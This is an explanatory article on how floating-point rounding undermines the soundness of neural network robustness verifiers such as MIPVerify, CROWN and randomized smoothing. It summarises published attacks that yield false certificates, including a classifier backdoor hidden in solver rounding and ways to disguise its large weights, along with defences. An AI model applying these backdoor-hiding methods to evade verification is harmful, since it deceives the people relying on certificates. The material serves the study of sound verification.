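# Floating-point rounding error and the soundness of neural network verifiers

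## What does a verifier prove, and where does rounding enter?

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in some region. Its best-known use is against adversarial examples, pairs of inputs that look identical to a person but make an image classifier give different answers. Testing can find such pairs but cannot rule them out, because even a small region around one image contains far too many inputs to try. A verifier avoids this problem by reasoning about the whole region at once.

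Most verifiers assume that the network computes with real numbers. Deployed networks, and usually the verifiers themselves, use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of almost every operation. A guarantee can therefore hold for the network's formula but fail for the deployed program. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) gives inputs for which this happens.

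### The claim, and the tools that try to prove it

Take a classifier small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons, and two classes, A and B. The hidden neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where ReLU(a) equals a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. Class A scores h₁, class B scores h₂ + 0.25, and the network outputs the class with the higher score. At the input x = (1, 0.5) the hidden values are 1.5 and 0.5, the scores are 1.5 and 0.75, and the answer is A. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competing class, so here it is 0.75. As long as the margin stays positive the answer stays the same.

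The robustness claim for x is that every input within distance ε of x gets the same class as x. Jia and Rinard measure distance as the largest change in any single coordinate, so the region is a box. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses Euclidean distance, so the region is a ball. With more than two classes, x's class must keep a positive margin over every other class.

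A verifier is sound if every property it proves is true. It is complete if it always returns a proof when the property holds and a counterexample when it does not. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", which is inconvenient. Unsoundness is more serious because if a verifier can prove false properties, none of its proofs is a reliable guarantee.

Complete verifiers work by search. For the box with ε = 0.3, x₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.3 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.8. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron is active and the margin is 2x₂ − 0.25, which is at least 0.15. Where x₁ < x₂, that neuron outputs 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.25, which is at least 1.15. The smallest margin in the box is therefore 0.15, so the network is robust at x. Each ReLU that can switch on or off within the region may double the number of cases, so the running time can grow very quickly with the size of the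 network. MIPVerify, the complete verifier that Jia and Rinard attacked, turns the whole problem into a mixed-integer linear program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) and uses the commercial solver Gurobi to find the smallest margin. According to Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, most of the leading verifiers instead bound the neurons layer by layer and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose.

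Without the splitting, that layer-by-layer calculation is called bound propagation. For the same box, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.9 and 2.1 and x₁ − x₂ between −0.1 and 1.1, so h₁ is at least 0.9 and h₂ at most 1.1. The margin is then at least 0.9 − 1.1 − 0.25 = −0.45, which is too loose a bound to prove the property, although the property is true. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.7, with the largest h₂, which needs x₁ = 1.3. With ε = 0.1, the same method gives a margin of at least 0.35, which proves the property. Better versions use linear bounds instead of plain ranges and give tighter results, but they are still incomplete.

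A certifier computes a safe region or radius around one input, usually with a quick conservative bound. The Lipschitz certifiers that Murray studies use a constant L such that the margin changes by at most L times the distance moved, and they certify x whenever the margin at x exceeds L·ε. In the small network, the first layer can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most √2, and so can the final subtraction of h₂ from h₁, so L = 2 is a valid constant. The check 0.75 > 2ε then certifies every Euclidean radius below 0.375. For real networks, the constant overestimates the network's sensitivity, so the certifier rejects some robust inputs, but the check takes milliseconds per input.

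### Floating-point numbers

All of these calculations used exact numbers. A floating-point format can represent only finitely many numbers, each a whole number with a limited count of binary digits (the significand) multiplied by a power of two. IEEE 754, the standard that nearly all processors follow, defines the common formats. Float16 keeps 11 significant bits, float32 keeps 24, and float64 keeps 53.

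Higham's textbook chapter *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002) illustrates the idea with a system of only three significant bits. From 1 to 2 its numbers are 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2. From 2 to 4 they go up in steps of 0.5, and from 4 to 7 in steps of 1. The gap doubles at every power of two, so relative precision stays roughly constant while absolute precision gets worse as numbers grow.

IEEE 754 requires each addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root to return the exact result, rounded. The default rule rounds to the nearest available number, and in a tie to the one whose last bit is 0. In the three-bit system, 4 + 0.5 falls halfway between 4 and 5 and rounds to 4, so (4 + 0.5) + 0.5 gives 4. But 0.5 + 0.5 is exactly 1, so 4 + (0.5 + 0.5) gives 5. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, and the order in which a program adds its terms can change the answer.

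Float32 behaves the same way at 2^24 = 16,777,216, above which its numbers are 2 apart. The sum 2^24 + 1 is a tie between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2 and rounds to 2^24. Subtracting 2^24 then gives 0, whereas float64 gives 1 because it can represent 2^24 + 1 exactly. The error comes entirely from the addition, since subtracting two floating-point numbers within a factor of two of each other is always exact.

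The same sum can make a proof that holds in real arithmetic fail for the float32 program. Suppose the small classifier gets an extra layer that adds 2^24 to both hidden values, and its output layer subtracts 2^24 before adding the 0.25 for class B. In real arithmetic this changes nothing, so the smallest margin for ε = 0.3 is still 0.15. In float32, the input x′ = (0.75, 0.25), which lies inside the box, gives hidden values of 1 and 0.5. Both 2^24 + 1 and 2^24 + 0.5 round to 2^24, so the subtraction leaves 0 and 0, the scores are 0 for A and 0.25 for B, and the program answers B. At x it answers A, because 2^24 + 1.5 rounds up to 2^24 + 2. The proof is therefore a false certificate for the float32 program, meaning that it certifies an input as robust although the executed network gives a permitted nearby input a different class. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a layer, and rounding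 errors in ordinary networks are far smaller.

At the ends of a format's range, rounding is no longer a small relative error. The largest finite float16 value is 65,504, so 256 × 256 = 65,536 overflows to infinity. Infinity minus infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), and any ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a verifier that reports a proof unless it finds a lower bound at or below zero would report a proof when the bound is NaN. At the other end, subnormal numbers fill the gap between zero and the smallest positive number with full precision. They are evenly spaced, so they have fewer significant digits as they shrink. Some software replaces them with zero to save time. Murray ran his models outside TensorFlow because its float32 code does this.

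IEEE 754 does not prescribe results for functions such as the exponential, so two mathematical libraries can return different values for the same sigmoid or tanh input. ReLU is easier to handle because it returns either its input or zero, without rounding.

### How large the error can be

Numerical analysts summarise all this in a standard error model. Write fl(x∘y) for the computed result of an operation ∘. If nothing overflows, then

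fl(x∘y) = (x∘y)(1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u and |η| ≤ a.

The unit roundoff u, the largest relative error of one rounded operation, is 2^-24 for float32, 2^-11 for float16 and 2^-53 for float64. The term η covers results in the subnormal range, where no relative bound holds. The constant a is half the smallest subnormal, or 2^-150 in float32. At most one of δ and η is nonzero in any one operation, and η is always zero for addition and subtraction. Software that flushes subnormals to zero needs a larger a.

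A network layer consists mostly of dot products: a neuron multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the products. Each product wᵢzᵢ picks up one factor (1 + δ) when the computer rounds it and at most n − 1 more as it passes through the additions. The computed sum therefore equals the exact sum with each term changed by a relative amount of at most

γₙ = (1 + u)^n − 1,

and, leaving underflow aside, the error of the whole sum is at most γₙ times the sum of the absolute values |wᵢzᵢ|. No product passes through more than n − 1 additions in any order of summation, so the bound holds for every order. It also holds with a fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding.

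An image from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. For a first-layer neuron in float32, n·u = 784 × 2^-24 and γₙ is about 4.7 × 10^-5. If the absolute values of the products add up to 100, the computed sum is off by at most 0.005. An image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 input values. In float16, n·u = 3,072 / 2,048 = 1.5 and γₙ is about 3.5, so the error bound is 3.5 times the sum of the absolute values of the products, which is too large to guarantee even the sign of the result.

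| Format | Significant bits | Unit roundoff u | Largest finite number | γₙ for n = 784 | γₙ for n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | 4.9 × 10^-4 | 65,504 | 0.47 | 3.5 |
| float32 | 24 | 6.0 × 10^-8 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 4.7 × 10^-5 | 1.8 × 10^-4 |
| float64 | 53 | 1.1 × 10^-16 | 1.8 × 10^308 | 8.7 × 10^-14 | 3.4 × 10^-13 |

Many textbooks replace γₙ with the simpler nu/(1 − nu), which is a valid bound only while n·u is below 1. At n·u = 1.5, for example, it equals −3. Murray keeps the exact form, which is defined for every n, but his certifier still rejects any model with a layer where n·u reaches 1, because a bound that large, though valid, is too loose to certify anything.

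The bound scales with the size of the terms, not the result. When large terms cancel, as in 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, an error that is tiny relative to the terms can be larger than the result. For that sum the bound permits an error of about 6, and the true error is 1. Such slack is normal, because the bound covers the case where every rounding goes the wrong way by the full amount. *Floating Point Arithmetic* gives a rule of thumb that typical errors grow with the square root of n, which for 784 terms in float32 means about 1.7 × 10^-6. The rule treats rounding errors as random and independent, but they are neither. It may well be a good guess for an ordinary input, but a verifier has to cover the worst input in the region, which an attacker may be looking for.

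### Two places where rounding acts

Rounding enters both when the deployed network computes its scores and when the verifier computes the bounds its proof relies on. In the classifier with the extra layer, only the network's arithmetic had rounding error. It is just as easy to construct an example where only the verifier's does. Suppose a verifier's lower bound on the margin works out as 2^24 − (2^24 + 1) + 0.5. Its exact value is −0.5, which proves nothing. Evaluated in float32 from left to right, with the bracket first, it is +0.5, so the verifier reports a proof that the exact bound does not support.

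Fixing the verifier's rounding error does not fix the network's, or the reverse. Murray describes a formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues that avoids rounding by computing entirely in exact fractions. Tobler and colleagues point out that its proofs are still about a network that executes in real arithmetic. Running the verifier in float64 likewise reduces only the verifier's error, not the error of a network that runs in float32. Conversely, a verifier might add a correct allowance for the network's rounding and then lose the benefit through rounding errors in its own arithmetic. The usual protection against the verifier's own errors is directed rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that the true value stays between them.

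Jia and Rinard found that the complete verifiers of the time rarely had either protection. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, can in principle reason exactly about real numbers or floating-point numbers. The ones used for neural networks calculated in ordinary floating point instead because it was faster, and mixed-integer solvers generally used it too. Some bound-propagation tools did keep rounded upper and lower bounds, but only for networks that compute their layers as plain dot products.

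### What the proof is about

A claim that a verifier is sound is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which function the proof covers. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) points out that a network needs an interpretation before anyone can verify it, and that the same weights define different functions in real arithmetic, float32 and 8-bit integers.

The real-arithmetic network is the function that the formula defines when every operation is exact. Most published verifiers analyse this function, which is the easiest target because its pieces are linear and optimisation tools apply directly. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the difference between this function and the running program the implementation gap, and notes that most publications in the field silently assume that a guarantee about the function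 also holds for the program. However, a network that is robust in real arithmetic can fail in float32, and a counterexample to the real-arithmetic network may be harmless when the program runs because rounding pushes the score back to the right side.

A verifier can instead target one fixed execution, meaning a particular program, number format and order of operations on particular hardware. This is what a user of that program wants to know about, but it is narrow. Jia and Rinard list five ways the PyTorch framework can compute the same convolution (a layer that slides a small filter across an image), two on ordinary processors and three on graphics cards. One of them, the Winograd method, is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. The five usually produce different errors on the same images, so a proof that tracks every rounding in one does not cover the other four.

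The broadest target for a verifier is every execution that an environment allows, which matters when a compiler, a library or a graphics card can choose the order of the additions. The bound γₙ holds for any order of adding up a dot product, so a verifier that relies on it need not know which order was used. The bound does not extend to the Winograd method, which computes the result through different sums. Covering every execution this way introduces slack from the worst-case bound, which a verifier can avoid by modeling one execution bit by bit.

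## How were verifiers first shown to certify false claims?

Researchers had noticed that complete verifiers occasionally gave wrong answers on large benchmarks before anyone deliberately searched for errors. Two groups then attacked the verifier MIPVerify. Jia and Rinard kept an ordinary trained network and searched for inputs for which rounding error makes the certificate false. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network that causes rounding errors in the verifier's solver, leading it to a wrong answer. Both attacks depend on how MIPVerify formulates the problem for its solver.

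### Robustness as a mixed-integer program

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) introduced MIPVerify, which uses a solver to search the box for an input that gives some other class a higher score than the correct one. If no such input exists, the program is infeasible, and the network is robust at that point. Jia and Rinard use the equivalent version already described, in which the solver finds the smallest margin in the box.

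The weighted sums in a network are already linear, but ReLU is not. Suppose the input s of a ReLU can range from l to u, where l is negative and u positive. MIPVerify adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and constrains the output z by

z ≥ s, z ≥ 0, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ s − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the second and third constraints force z to be 0. If a = 1, the first and fourth force z to equal s. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly, provided that a is exactly 0 or 1 and the solver's arithmetic is correct.

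In the small two-input classifier with ε = 0.3, the second hidden neuron needs such a variable because its input ranges from −0.1 to 1.1. The first neuron doesn't need one because it is active everywhere in the box. MIPVerify looks for these stable neurons first, using interval bounds and then slower linear programs, because each variable it avoids reduces the search. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of only 121 per image needed a variable. For that network and ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and certified the rest. The 4.38% was the first exact figure of this kind for an MNIST classifier.

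### What the solver's tolerances leave open

Gurobi, MIPVerify's usual solver, calculates in float64 and accepts small violations of the constraints. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver by default treats a constraint as satisfied if the violation is at most 10^-6, and an integer variable as an integer if it is within 10^-5 of one. These tolerances are absolute, so they don't scale with the size of the quantities involved.

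For a ReLU, a can therefore be 0.00001 while the solver treats it as 0. In the small classifier, the constraint z ≤ 1.1a then lets the neuron output up to 1.1 × 10^-5 when the true output is 0. This error grows with u. In the manual's example, the bound is 10^6 and a variable that should be 0 can reach 9.999. MIPVerify computes tight values of l and u mainly for speed, but these bounds also keep the error small.

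Leaks like this add network states that cannot occur, so they tend to produce false counterexamples, which a user can expose by running the network. A false certificate needs the opposite error, in which the solver discards a point that satisfies the constraints. According to the manual, this can happen when a variable ranges up to 10^10 and the tolerance is 10^-6. The solver then has to be accurate to one part in 10^16, which is more precision than float64 has, and any rounding may lead it to reject the truly optimal solution as infeasible.

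Tightening the tolerances can make this worse. AIMMS, which sells optimisation software with Gurobi built in, warns in *GUROBI MIP Integrality* that Gurobi may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible if the integrality or feasibility tolerance is too small. MIPVerify takes infeasibility to mean that the network is robust, so this error could lead it to certify a false claim.

The version that minimises the margin has a similar weakness, because the solver stops when no variable can lower the margin at a rate of more than about 10^-6 per unit of movement. The minimum it reports can therefore be slightly too high. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* states that, for models with integer variables, the company cannot prove mathematically that the returned solution is optimal. A reported minimum margin of +10^-7 is therefore weak evidence that the true minimum is positive. Methods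 for computing safe bounds on linear programs already existed, but according to Jia and Rinard nobody had applied them to neural networks.

### Borderline inputs for an ordinary network

On a typical test image, the smallest margin in the box is much larger than any of these errors. An attacker who cannot change the network has to find an input whose smallest margin is not much larger. Jia and Rinard prove (Proposition 1) that such inputs exist for any continuous network that classifies at least one input robustly as class t and does not classify every input as t. For every E > 0, some input x₀ has a smallest class-t margin over its box that is greater than 0 but less than E.

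Let f(x) be the smallest margin over the box around x. Because the network is continuous, f is continuous. It is positive at the robust input and negative at any input that gets another class. Along a path between two such inputs, f takes every value in between, including values between 0 and E. Better training can therefore move the borderline inputs but cannot remove them.

In the small classifier, dimming the input (1, 0.5) can bring its worst neighbour close to a tie. If we multiply the input by a brightness factor α and keep ε = 0.3, the smallest margin over the box is α − 0.85 for α near 1. That margin is 0.15 at full brightness and 10^-7 at α = 0.8500001, where the dimmed input itself still has a margin of 0.6.

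Jia and Rinard's attack also starts by dimming a natural image. It uses binary search until MIPVerify certifies the image at brightness α but not at another brightness less than 10^-7 lower. The solver often becomes very slow this close to the boundary. When it exceeds a time limit, the attack switches from binary search to trying 16 evenly spaced brightness values.

The attack next looks for the input in the box with the smallest margin. MIPVerify returns an input only when it finds a counterexample, and it reports none for the dimmed image. So the attack subtracts a tolerance τ from the margin, by changing only a bias in the last layer, and searches for the value of τ at which the verdict changes. It stops when a value that MIPVerify certifies and a value that it refutes are less than 10^-7 apart. The counterexample for the refuted value is an input in the original box whose margin is almost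 the smallest possible.

Finally, the attack runs the deployed program on that input and tries to push its margin below zero. It adds random noise of at most 2 × 10^-7 to one small patch of pixels at a time, keeps the change if the program's margin falls, and repeats this for up to 1,000 rounds. After each change it moves the image back inside the box, whose limits it checks in both float32 and float64, so the result also meets the solver's definition of a permitted input. The noise barely changes the exact score but changes the rounding errors irregularly. Jia and Rinard demonstrated this by changing a single pixel by up to 10^-6. The scores varied irregularly, even though no ReLU switched on or off and the exact function was therefore linear over that range.

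Jia and Rinard trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, both with a method designed to make networks robust. MIPVerify certified 94.63% of the MNIST test images for ε = 0.1 and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images for ε = 2/255. They then took 32 certified images from each data set and attacked them under each of the five PyTorch convolution methods. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

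| Convolution method | MNIST successes (of 32) | CIFAR-10 successes (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, Nvidia library, matrix-based | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Nvidia library, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attack treats each method separately because, when the exact margin is almost zero, the method's own rounding errors determine the sign of the computed margin. An input that flips the sign for one method may therefore not flip it for the other four. The Winograd method, with its larger errors, was the easiest to flip on both data sets.

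The certificates may still be false in the 238 cases where the attack failed. Jia and Rinard attribute the failures to solver timeouts, which left the search with a starting input too far from a tie, and to differences between the verifier's arithmetic and the program's. The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where the starting input had a margin below 8.3 × 10^-7 in the deployed program. In 18 of those, the program misclassified the starting input even without added noise. The largest starting margin that the attack overcame was 3.2 × 10^-4.

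Jia and Rinard do not report checking the 82 inputs in exact arithmetic, so solver error may have made some of the certificates false for the real-arithmetic network as well. Rounding in the deployed program is probably the main cause of the false certificates, since the programs ran in float32 and the solver in float64. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, say that the attack works only when the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions. But the solver's tolerance of 10^-6 is not small compared with the margins involved, so it is hard to rule out solver error as a contributor.

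Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying a slightly larger box than the one claimed, for example verifying ε = 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. They argue that without a bound on the verifier's own error, nobody could know how much slack was enough. They also cite a report that MIPVerify returned NaN on pruned networks (networks with many weights removed), an error that no small change in ε would account for.

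### A constructed network that misleads CROWN

Incomplete verifiers are harder to attack through inputs alone because their bounds are loose. Jia and Rinard ran CROWN, a verifier that propagates linear bounds through the network, on the same MNIST images. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 originals but none of the dimmed versions, whereas MIPVerify certified all 64 images.

They therefore considered a stronger attacker who also supplies the network, as could happen if a company accepts networks from outsiders based on a verifier's report. Their example passes a 13 × 13 image through a convolution and two fully connected layers with random weights. The biases are large enough to keep every ReLU in these layers active throughout the box, which makes this part of the network linear there. A single neuron u follows, whose bias is the largest value that still keeps it switched off for every input in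 the box. The final scores are u for one class and the constant 10^-7 for the other. Since u is always 0, the second class always wins, and CROWN proves this.

The proof fails because the verifier and the network compute the same linear function differently. To save time, a verifier usually merges always-active layers by multiplying their weight matrices together. The deployed program applies the layers one after another and rounds the result after each. The exact value is 0 at the corner of the box where the input to u is highest, so rounding only has to raise the computed value above 10^-7. The same noise search, started from that corner and extended to 10,000 iterations, found adversarial inputs for all five convolution methods.

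A gap of 10^-7 between two scores would look odd to anyone who inspected the network. Jia and Rinard note that the attacker can multiply the scores by 10^7 and clip them to the range from −2 to 2, so that the scores look normal and the rounding error is as large as they are. The attacker can also split the factor of 10^7 across several layers that each multiply by 10.

### Hiding a backdoor in the solver's rounding

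Zombori and colleagues did not rely on near-ties at all. Their network has one input x between 0 and 1. Its first neurons compute a value B that equals 1 for x up to 0.5 and drops below 1 after that. The important neuron is

C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1),

where ω is at least 2^54. For x up to 0.5, C is 1. Just above 0.5, the term ωB falls so far below ω that C is 0. The network answers one class when C is 1 and the other when C is 0, so each class gets about half of the inputs.

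The deployed network adds the bias of 1 last, so it correctly computes ω − ω + 1 = 1. A program that computes ω + 1 − ω instead gets 0, because float64 numbers are 4 apart just above 2^54 and ω + 1 rounds to ω. C then appears to be 0 for every input, and the network appears to have only one answer. The attacker can fix the order of addition in the deployed program, but the order in the solver depends on its simplification steps and search rules, which are mostly secret in commercial products.

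The tests used 17 values of ω, from 2^54 to 2^70, and 500 values of the parameter that sets how steeply B falls. For each combination, MIPVerify had to decide whether every input in the range gets the same class as x = 0.75. In every network, some inputs get a different class, but MIPVerify reported all the networks as robust with each of three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source GLPK).

A weight of 2^54 is easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues also spread it over 20 or 50 extra layers, which lowers the average weight per layer to about 6.5 or 2.1. MIPVerify still gave the wrong answer for every network with ω above 2^54, and for at least 92% of those with ω at exactly 2^54. Gurobi's manual explains why small weights do not help, using the example of a coefficient of 10^6 replaced by a chain of six factors of 10. A tiny violation at one end of the chain still grows a million-fold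 by the other.

They then used the construction as a switch inside the MNIST classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had reported an adversarial error of 4.38%. If the top-left pixel is above 0.05, the switch moves every predicted digit up by one, so that a 3 becomes a 4. The modified network holds two copies of the ten class scores, one shifted by a place, and the switch suppresses one of them. The top-left pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so the test accuracy stayed at 98.11%. An attacker can trigger this backdoor in any image by raising that pixel by just over 0.05, well within the change of 0.1 per pixel that the verification allowed. The true adversarial error is therefore 100%, but MIPVerify still reported 4.38%.

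The deployed program computes C correctly here, so it makes no harmful rounding error. The certificate is false even for the real-arithmetic network, and an exact solver would have found the backdoor. For Jia and Rinard's borderline inputs, an exact solver could prove only that the real-arithmetic network is robust, and the deployed program could still misclassify them.

In preliminary tests, Zombori and colleagues also tried the attack on other verifiers. On the backdoored classifier, Neurify, which also relies on linear programs, declared all 1,000 images it processed safe, though infinite and NaN values among its bounds suggest that a programming fault may have contributed. The geometric verifier nnenum wrongly declared 180 of 980 images safe, and RefinePoly, which combines bound propagation with a mixed-integer solver, did so for 33 of 980. ReluVal, which works with intervals, could run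 only the small network, for which it gave the correct answer. In 2025, Szász and colleagues repeated the test on a newer set of tools with 100 MNIST images. MIPVerify, RefinePoly and a branch-and-bound verifier called MN-BaB still issued false certificates, but the float64 versions of β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN did not, and neither did DeepPoly or DeepZ. Szász and colleagues attribute the failures to numerical errors in those verifiers' optimisation steps. Bounds with directed rounding are safe against this particular attack because they place 2^54 + 1 − 2^54 between 0 and 4, which includes the correct value of 1.

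Ordinary testing does not reliably catch a backdoor that the verifier misses. Two standard attack programs found the one-pixel backdoor, one in over 30% of images and the other in over 90%. When Zombori and colleagues changed the trigger to a pattern of nine pixels, some bright and some dark, both success rates fell below 3%, the same as for the original classifier.

### A defence and its limits

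Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight by a random fraction of at most ε before verification, where ε is the size of the change to the weights, not of the box. With ε = 10^-9, the test accuracy of both the original and the backdoored classifier stayed the same, and so did the original's adversarial error of 4.38%. But the two huge weights in the switch no longer cancel. Each can shift by up to about 18 million when ω is 2^54, so the bias of 1 no longer matters. In about half of the cases the difference between the two weights comes out negative and the switch stays off permanently, while in the rest it comes out positive and the backdoor still works but no longer depends on a 1 that rounding can erase.

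With Gurobi as the solver, MIPVerify then gave the correct answer for every small network whose switch still worked. For the backdoored classifier, it found the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images with ε = 10^-9, but only 75.85% with ε = 10^-3. Because a single random change may disable the backdoor, the paper suggests repeating the verification with several random changes or approving only the changed network for use.

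The defence works against this attack because the attack needs two large numbers to cancel exactly. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible. They also doubt that higher precision in the solver would be enough, since an attacker could then design a network whose rounding error occurs in the deployed program but not in the solver. Szász and colleagues later built backdoors of that kind, triggered by the precision or the order of addition in the deployed program. Random changes to the weights do not stop Jia and Rinard's first attack, because the changed network is still continuous and so, by Proposition 1, has borderline inputs of its own.

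## Does a cautious certifier's safety margin absorb the rounding?

MIPVerify computes the smallest margin almost exactly, so even a tiny rounding error can make its verdict wrong. Most certifiers are looser, which is why CROWN certified none of Jia and Rinard's dimmed images. If a certifier proves a radius of 0.3 for an input whose true safe radius is 0.5, a rounding error of a few millionths seems harmless. This slack, the difference between the robustness a certifier proves and the robustness the network has, generally seems to hide rounding error in ordinary networks at ordinary radii, but users can't rely on it as a guarantee.

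### How a computed radius becomes too large

A linear classifier shows what happens when there is no slack at all. It computes a score w·x + b and answers A if the score is positive and B otherwise. The distance from x to the nearest input with the other answer is exactly

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. According to Murray, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein showed that rounding in this kind of calculation can push a certified radius above its true value, and they found adversarial examples inside the excess.

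Suppose the classifier has a single input, a weight of 3 and a bias of 1. At x = 0 the score is 1 and the true radius is 1/3. The nearest float32 number to 1/3 is about 0.3333333433, which is slightly larger. The input x′ = −0.3333333433 therefore lies within the certified radius, but its exact score is about −3 × 10^-8, so the answer is B. The float32 program rounds this score to 0, which also gives B. In float64 the nearest number to 1/3 is slightly smaller than 1/3, so the same certificate is safe.

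With many inputs, an attacker has many more points to try. Jin and colleagues start with a step of the certified length straight towards the decision boundary. For each coordinate of that step, they list its value and the two nearest floating-point numbers on either side. They then try random combinations of these values, looking for one that changes the answer without exceeding the certified radius. The combinations are all almost the same step, but their lengths and scores round differently.

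Measuring the step also involves rounding, so Jin and colleagues count successes in two ways. The weak test accepts a step if its computed length is at most the certified radius. The strong test requires a computed upper bound on the length to be within the radius. Only the strong test is conclusive, because a step that passes only the weak test may be slightly longer than the radius, in which case it does not disprove the certificate.

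They first attacked linear classifiers with random weights and up to 100 inputs, using 10,000 classifiers for each number of inputs. As the number of inputs grew, the success rate rose and then levelled off at around 50% on the weak test and 5% on the strong one. The 50% ceiling arises because rounding makes the radius too large about half the time and too small the other half, which they checked in float64. The excess was only about 10^-15.

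They also trained 45 linear classifiers on MNIST, one for each pair of digits. On the weak test, the attack worked against 44 of them, with success rates up to 23.24% (for the digits 1 and 5). On the strong test, it worked against 11, with success rates up to 0.16%. In one weak-test success, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the computed length of the perturbation was 333.6087764918924. These perturbations reach the classifier's boundary and are large enough for a person to notice, and the certificate is wrong only in its last digits.

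### Neural networks with little slack

There is no simple formula for the distance to a neural network's decision boundary, so Jin and colleagues treat the network as linear around the current image and move in the direction that most favours another class. They take steps of length 10^-5, recomputing the direction as ReLUs switch on or off, until the predicted class changes. They then run a verifier on the original image with a radius equal to the computed length of the total change. A sound verifier must not certify this radius, because the region contains the misclassified image they found.

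| Method under attack | Network (all on MNIST) | Images attacked or certified | Successes on the weak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | One hidden neuron, positive weights, digits 0 and 1 | 2,078 | 53 (2.6%) |
| Mixed-integer solver | 100 hidden neurons, positive weights | 8,406 | 5,108 (60.8%) |
| Mixed-integer solver | 100 hidden neurons, ordinary training | 9,671 | 1,531 (15.8%) |
| Randomized smoothing, 100 samples | 100 hidden neurons, digits 0 and 1 | 1,042 | 220 (21.1%) |
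| Randomized smoothing, 10,000 samples | Same network | 2,066 | 99 (4.8%) |

Unlike Jia and Rinard, Jin and colleagues attack unaltered test images, which they regard as a stronger attack. But they choose the radius separately for each image so that it just reaches a known adversarial example. A user who checks every image at the same radius would rarely encounter such a borderline case.

These results are also weaker evidence against slack than they appear from the percentages. The networks trained with positive weights and biases are nearly linear because their ReLUs stay active, so β-CROWN has almost nothing to overestimate. The mixed-integer solver is exact apart from its tolerances, so it has no slack either. Each adversarial image lies at most one step of 10^-5 past the boundary, so the margin is probably small enough that Gurobi's tolerance of 10^-6 could explain some of the false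 certificates. All the neural-network figures also come from the weak test.

Randomized smoothing is more cautious. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy with the network, and takes a majority vote. The certified radius depends on the size of the majority, after allowing for sampling error. The figures in the table are for the largest noise level that Jin and colleagues tried. At the smallest noise level, the attack succeeded on only 5 of 2,111 images with 100 samples and 1 of 2,115 with 10,000.

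Sampling noise, rather than rounding, may be the main cause of these successes. The vote is random, and the attack tries 1,000 slightly different perturbations per image, so a close vote has many chances to flip. The success rates also fall sharply with more samples, as sampling noise would. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the method's permitted failure probability, which was 0.1%. A constructed example in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) is harder to attribute to sampling noise, since it has a certified radius of 1.26 and an adversarial example at distance 0.8.

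### Repairing the radius

Like Jia and Rinard, Jin and colleagues reject claiming a slightly smaller radius, because no single allowance is always large enough. They describe a linear classifier with inputs and a bias of 3.3 × 10^9 and weights of 3.3 × 10^-9, whose radius error reaches about 1,000. The radius is more than 10^16, so the relative error is tiny, but any fixed allowance chosen for ordinary classifiers would be too small here.

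Their remedy is to compute R using interval arithmetic with directed rounding, which tracks a lower and an upper bound for every number in the calculation, and to report the lower bound on R. They prove that this radius is sound whenever the original formula is sound in real arithmetic and every operation in it has a safe interval version. For the classifier with weight 3, the reported radius drops to 0.3333333135, and the input at that distance still has a positive score of about 6 × 10^-8.

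With this change, the success rate against random linear classifiers fell to 0% on both tests for every number of inputs. The loss in radius is negligible in such small calculations, but the arithmetic takes more computation, because multiplying two intervals means finding the smallest and largest of four products. Jin and colleagues demonstrated the method only for linear classifiers and left its use in other verifiers to later work.

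The theorem also takes the network's output at x as given, so it covers rounding errors in the calculation that turns this output into a radius, but not those the network makes at other inputs in the region. If the network's rounding errors are large, the program can still misclassify an input within a correctly computed radius.

### Slack shrinks with the radius

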